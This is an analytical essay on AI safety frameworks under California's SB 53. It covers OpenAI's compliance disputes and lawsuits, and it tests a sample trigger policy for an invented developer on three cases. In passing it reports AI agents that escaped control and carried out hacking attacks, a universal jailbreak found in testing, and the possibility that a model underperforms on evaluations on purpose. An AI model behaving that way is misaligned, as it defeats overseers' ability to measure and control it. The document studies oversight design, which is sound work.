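The first public dispute over SB 53 came about a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model and that the company had not put them in place.

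*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It had explained this reading in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group indicated that the model lacked such autonomy, though OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

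OpenAI's reading may be what its staff originally meant, but the company should have clarified it before a model reached the threshold. The dispute also exposes another gap in the law, because a developer that reinterprets a clause can say it has modified nothing and therefore owes no new text or justification. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public penalty followed.

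OpenAI has two frameworks, which makes it less clear which promises SB 53 enforces. When it published the Frontier Governance Framework in May, OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. If only the newer document counts as the statutory framework, OpenAI could weaken the stricter promises in the older one without the 30-day duty applying. OpenAI's planned revision of the Preparedness Framework could test this.

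The newer document soon led to another allegation. It calls for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such levels in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's Romanian report *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*. OpenAI, which assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead, denies breaking the law. This allegation is easier to check than the one about GPT-5.3-Codex, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework with each release, and readers can see whether the summary is there.

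California sued OpenAI on November 16 under older laws, the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

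California is seeking a penalty of only $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. But it also wants the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. The court has not ruled, but if the state wins, ordinary consumer law may protect safety commitments better than the law written for them. OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

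Other states have taken similar action. In August, fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and privacy laws, and asked it to stop tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Florida's Attorney General went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from continuing frontier work without outside oversight, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. If a court granted that request, it would create a "stop unless approved" rule that OpenAI couldn't amend. But courts act after something has gone wrong, so lawsuits are a poor substitute for a trigger fixed in advance.

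### Proposals for binding triggers

Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay outlines legislation that would come much closer to a statutory trigger. A developer would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could also block risky training. The wait resembles annawang's proposal for a testing period before internal use, but a company could not shorten the wait by editing its own framework.

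A 90-day wait would be a sacrifice for developers, because at METR's latest rate the time horizon of AI models grows by a factor of almost 1.8 in that time. Developers would therefore push hard for a narrow definition of "much stronger". The law should require each model to be compared with the last one that went through the wait, so that developers can't avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly stronger models.

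OpenAI's August 2026 proposal for SB 53 is more modest. It would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into another organisation's systems, and to strengthen security throughout development. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that developers should also have to notify the victims promptly. These changes would address the law's narrow definition of an incident but would not stop a developer from weakening its framework in the month before a release.

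OpenAI asked for the changes in the last days of California's legislative session, and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* doubted they could pass in time. Lehane also wants mandatory federal rules and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. These could produce a binding trigger, but his post doesn't propose a threshold or say who would enforce it.

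Critics object that such rules protect the companies already in the lead. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argued that the costs of staff, technology and review committees would fall hardest on newcomers and give OpenAI a regulatory "moat" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI had made the same point a year earlier, while lobbying for fewer state requirements. Kimura accepted that the protections might be necessary anyway.

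The objection is strongest against rules with high fixed costs, such as constant monitoring. The $500 million revenue test exempts most newcomers from SB 53's framework duties, and Lehane also wants federal rules to cover only a handful of well-resourced labs. Publishing a framework change 90 days early would cost any company very little.

A legally required waiting period doesn't change a developer's lead if its rival must wait just as long. Suppose one developer finishes a model 90 days before its rival, and each must wait 75 days before using its model for research. The leader starts on day 75 and the rival on day 165, so the lead stays at 90 days. But if the law exempts the rival because it is small or foreign, the rival starts on day 90 and the lead shrinks to 15 days. The wait would then help the rival, which is good for competition but could leave the less careful company in front.

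### Federal law and the states

Overriding the state laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. President Trump's executive order of December 11, 2025 can't repeal them, but it tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

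The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* reports that by June 2026, two House members had drafted a bipartisan Great American AI Act, and OpenAI had published a blueprint for writing SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill into federal law. In September, Lehane was still urging Congress to act, but later that month the heads of the largest AI companies signed the voluntary White House pledge, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore remain the main American rules on changing a framework.

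SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it or that it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Congress overrode it without a replacement, developers in California would no longer have to follow their frameworks or explain changes to them within 30 days. The state's case against OpenAI doesn't rest on SB 53, so it might survive, depending on how broadly Congress wrote the override.

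## A sample trigger policy, tested on three cases

American law leaves developers to write their own triggers, and the EU Code lets them choose where to put them. Much therefore depends on the drafting, which is easiest to judge from an example. This one uses an invented developer, Larch. Its numbers were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and are not recommendations.

Larch's plan for its next model is:

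- 1,000 units of training compute, used at 10 units a day for 100 days
- eight weeks of outside testing before release
- 10 percent of the company's compute for safety work, out of about 2,000 units a quarter for all purposes
- a published forecast of the model's time horizon, with a 90 percent band of 16 to 32 hours halfway through training and 32 to 64 hours at the end

### The policy

The policy has to be short enough for everyone it binds to read. Its format comes from *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a one-page sample from Google. That page names its author and approver, sets a date for revisiting the rules and states that a freeze is not a punishment. METR (2025) has released a much longer template for a whole safety framework into the public domain, with headings for the timing of assessments, the expected arrival of higher risk tiers and the resources for evaluation.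 Larch's triggers would fit under those headings.

| | Compute | Testing time | Safety compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Projected total is 25% over the current plan or 50% over the original | Outside testers would have the model for less than six weeks | Safety work gets under 8% of compute in a quarter | Best estimate is above the forecast band |
| Owner of the measure | Head of infrastructure | Release manager | Financial controller | Head of evaluations |
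| Immediate response | Training may not pass the level that set off the trigger | No release and no announced date | No new training run starts | Only testers may use the model; training pauses if a quick check confirms the result |
| Decider | Review lead | Review lead | Review lead | Board's safety committee |
| Time limit | 2 working days for a quick check, then 10 for a full review | Same | Same | Same |
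| Default if nobody decides | The run ends at that level | The release moves to allow six weeks | The shortfall is added to next quarter's 10% | Training stays paused |

Five rules apply to all the triggers:

1. The owner's software reports a met condition the same day to the review lead, a board member and an outside evaluator, who also holds dated copies of every plan and forecast. The review lead is a named executive who does not set launch dates, and has a named deputy.
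2. A quick check may dismiss an alarm only for a written reason, such as a faulty reading. Every other alarm goes to a full review.
3. Managers may revise the current plan, but only a full review can replace the original one.
4. A waiver must be in writing, cover one run or release, expire after 30 days and state what harm a delay would do. A rival's launch is not enough. The review lead may sign the first waiver in a year, and the board must sign any others. Every quarter, Larch publishes the number of waivers and the number of times each condition was met.
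5. A stricter rule applies at once. A weaker rule does not apply to any model already in training.

Larch also has to define "outside". Anthropic has a good definition in its rules for external reviewers. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in the company, its staff must have no close personal ties there, and its success should not depend entirely on continued work for such companies.

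The last rule matters most when a deadline is near. CSET makes a similar point about the EU Code, which lets developers choose how much risk they will accept but requires them to define it beforehand, so they can't adjust it just before a release decision.

*Applying the Escalation Policy* (Tipton and Bramley, 2018) advises engineers to "war-game" any policy of this kind with hypothetical scenarios to expose edge cases and unclear wording. Larch's policy has several edge cases and several unclearly worded passages.

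### A compute overrun after two re-baselinings

Larch's new model learns more slowly than expected, and the training team revises its plan twice.

| Day of training | Event | Growth over the current plan | Growth over the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | New plan for 1,200 units | 20% | 20% |
| 80 | New plan for 1,420 units | 18% | 42% |
| 120 | Projection of 1,530 units | 8% | 53% |

On day 120, a Monday, the projection rises more than 50 percent above the original plan and the software sends its alert. The run has used 1,200 units and is allowed to continue to 1,500, which it will reach on day 150, so no chips sit idle during the review.

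The quick check ends on day 122 and confirms the projection. The alarm could have been dismissed if the software had counted some work twice, but it had not. Most of the extra compute is for a longer stage of practice tasks.

The full review is due by day 136. It shows that the security team and the outside testers have prepared for a model of 1,000 units. The review lead allows the run to reach 1,530 units on two conditions: an extra capability test at 1,400 units and two more weeks of outside testing.

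If Larch had measured growth only against its current plan, the policy would not have triggered a review, because no single increase reached 25 percent. GAO found an extreme case in the F/A-22 fighter programme. The Pentagon reported that the aircraft's unit cost had fallen by 0.33 percent in the four months since the latest re-baselining, but did not report that it had risen by 72 percent in total.

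The case also shows that the policy has a poor default. If the review lead never decides, the run ends at 1,500 units. That is 98 percent of what the team wanted, so the team has little reason to help complete the review. Larch should add a rule that it can't release the model until the review is complete.

Two weaknesses are harder to fix. The first is that managers who know the original plan is permanent will inflate it. With an original plan of 1,400 units, the second limit would be 2,100 and this overrun would go unnoticed. Larch can discourage padding by requiring managers to book testers and security work for the full planned size, and the outside evaluator can compare earlier plans with what the runs used. The second weakness is that the trigger counts only physical compute, so only the capability trigger could reveal a gain from better algorithms.

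### A rival's launch

Outside testers receive the finished model on Monday, day 1, and Larch plans to release it on day 57. On day 8, a rival launches a similar model. The next morning, Larch's head of product enters a new release date of day 22, which cuts testing from eight weeks to three. Real developers face the same pressure. When OpenAI shortened its tests in 2025, people involved said it wanted to keep up with competitors such as Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder.

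The scheduling software alerts the review lead on day 9 and blocks the new date. The head of product could still choose day 43, which leaves six weeks and requires no permission, but instead asks for a waiver because of the rival, a reason the policy doesn't allow.

By day 11, the quick check has confirmed that the request is genuine. The freeze matters here because the full review can last until day 25, three days after the proposed release.

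On day 12, the testers find a universal jailbreak. Engineers finish a repair on day 18. The release is on day 43, so the testers have 25 days to attack the repaired version. Under the shortened schedule, they would have had four days, including a weekend.

Testing the repair matters as much as finding the flaw. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak of this kind in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that its own tests confirmed this, but the institute could not verify the final configuration. The article doesn't attribute this to a short schedule, though a short schedule would make it more likely.

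Larch's policy should therefore reserve the last ten working days of testing for the exact version that customers will get. If engineers finished a repair on day 36, the release would have to move from day 43 to day 50.

On day 25, the review lead refuses the shorter test, and Larch releases the model on day 43. Three weeks, or 15 business days, would also have been short by the EU's standard. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, including the time to design them and analyse the results.

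The policy protected the six-week minimum but not the other two weeks of the original plan. If managers cut those two weeks at every launch, Larch's eight-week promise is really a six-week promise, and the company should say so.

The head of product might also call the launch a "preview" or offer it only to selected customers. Larch can prevent this by defining a release as any use by outsiders other than testers. Protecting the review lead is much harder, because the chief executive can replace an obstinate lead with someone more agreeable without changing the written policy. Requiring the board to approve a dismissal would help if the board is willing to refuse.

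### A capability jump halfway through training

On day 50 of training, a Monday, Larch tests the half-trained model. The best estimate of its time horizon is 45 hours, with a confidence interval from 25 to 80. The upper limit of the forecast band was 32 hours and the policy uses the best estimate, so the trigger fires.

Staff immediately restrict model access to testers. For the quick check, they repeat the test with new tasks, in case the old ones leaked into the training data. Training continues during the two-day check and uses another 20 units. The second result is 42 hours, so training pauses on day 52.

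Larch had expected the time horizon to double in the second half of training. If it still does, the finished model will reach about 84 hours, well beyond the 64 hours the company has prepared its safeguards for.

The head of training argues that the forecast was wrong and asks to widen the band to 50 hours. That may be a fair criticism, but the policy doesn't allow a weaker rule for a model already in training. The committee has to decide what to do about this model, and Larch can improve its forecasting for the next one.

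At this stage, the committee's main concern is containment. OpenAI says it relies heavily on isolation and monitoring during training because it is less certain how a model will behave at that point, and that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. Filters on customers' requests can wait until the model is released. On day 66, Larch's committee lets training resume in a more isolated system, with another test at 750 units. If the committee had not reached a decision, training would have stayed paused.

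The pause leaves 140 units of compute unused over two weeks, and Larch sensibly gives them to its safety team. But those units are 7 percent of the company's quarterly compute, so managers could meet most of the 8 percent minimum with compute they couldn't otherwise use, then cut the safety team's planned work. Larch should not count compute freed by a pause toward the minimum.

Managers could also end the run and start another from the same weights, with a new plan, a wider band and a weaker policy. The policy should treat any run that starts from an existing model's weights as further training of that model.

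Some problems would remain after these repairs. If the jump had come just after day 50, Larch would not have noticed until training ended. More frequent tests would shorten the gap, though each takes time. A model might also deliberately underperform, or score within the band while being unusually good at something the test doesn't cover, such as designing pathogens. Larch therefore still needs absolute thresholds. The evaluators know that a score above 32 hours can stop an expensive run, which is a reason to let the outside evaluator repeat some of their work.

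### What false alarms cost

Suppose each trigger has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm in any quarter. This is a reasonable guess for the capability trigger. With a 90 percent band, one test has about a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, and two independent tests in a quarter raise that to nearly 10 percent. If the four triggers are also independent of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in a quarter is

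1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%

Over a year, the chance is 81 percent. Larch should expect 0.4 false alarms a quarter, or about three every two years.

In practice the triggers are not independent. If Larch's total compute grows by 30 percent and the safety team's stays the same, the safety share falls from 10 percent to 7.7 percent, so one surge in training could set off two alarms. The expected number of alarms is still 0.4, but they would cluster, so Larch would have more quarters with none.

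Now suppose a full review takes six people ten days, or 60 staff-days, and a quick check takes two people two days, or 4 staff-days. If every false alarm led to a full review, the expected cost would be 0.4 × 60 = 24 staff-days a quarter. If quick checks dismiss 80 percent of false alarms, the cost is

0.4 × 4 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 60 = 6.4 staff-days

The two-level design therefore saves almost three-quarters of the work. It also shortens the freezes, which may matter more than the staff time saved. Google Cloud (2018) warns that if developers keep building features during a long freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows.

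Existing rules use or suggest this approach. Under the EU Code, the results of light evaluations can lead a developer to carry out a full assessment. Anthropic's policy suggests that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

A quick check will sometimes dismiss a real problem. If it dismisses one in ten, and Larch has one real alarm every ten quarters, it will miss one in 25 years. Over the same period, it will save about 1,760 staff-days on false alarms, or roughly eight years of one person's work. That is worthwhile if the missed problem is a slightly short test, but not if it is a model that can help someone make a biological weapon. For the capability trigger, a quick check should dismiss an alarm only if a repeated test falls within the band, and a model that reaches an absolute danger threshold should go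 straight to full review.

People doing a quick check may also settle on a plausible but wrong explanation. In one of Tipton and Bramley's scenarios, engineers blame a rise in errors on slow software. Their repairs go out on day 16 and don't work. By then, they can't undo the original change because too many others have followed it. Releases stop on day 20. Larch could guard against this by sending the second alarm of the same kind within a year to a full review, however convincing the explanation.

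### A checklist for outsiders

Two published methods are useful for judging a real policy. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) ask whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check. They divide these questions into seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators, such as whether the people who carry out the framework are protected from interference by the product team. They acknowledge that the grades depend heavily on judgement and that the rubric weights all its criteria equally, though some surely matter more.

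*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* applies 65 more specific criteria to twelve companies. Anthropic came first with 34 percent, Cohere came last with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 percent. The gap between the median company and the best existing practices was widest in governance, at 20 percent versus 75 percent. This is fairly encouraging, because naming who decides or setting a deadline requires no new science. However, the scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.

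An outsider can answer the first eight questions below from a good published policy. Answering the last four requires records. Those four deserve more weight because a company can write excellent rules and ignore them.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Could two strangers agree on whether the condition has been met? | Words such as "significant" or "as appropriate", with no number |
| What does the policy measure growth against? | Only the latest plan or the previous model |
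| Who measures, and who decides? | Someone who also sets the launch date, or an unnamed committee |
| What stops during a review? | Nothing, or so much that staff will avoid starting one |
| What happens if nobody decides in time? | The launch goes ahead |
| How do waivers end? | They have no expiry date, or the same person can keep renewing them |
| When can a weaker rule take effect? | On the day of publication, even for a model about to launch |
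| What do outside testers get besides time? | No access to a version with few safeguards, and no chance to test the final one |
| Who outside the company holds the original plans and forecasts? | Nobody, or a firm that depends on the company for its income |
| How often was each condition met, and what followed? | A count of waivers without a count of alarms |
| How many reviews changed anything? | None over several quarters |
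| Has the company disclosed its own lapses? | A perfect record that no outsider has checked |
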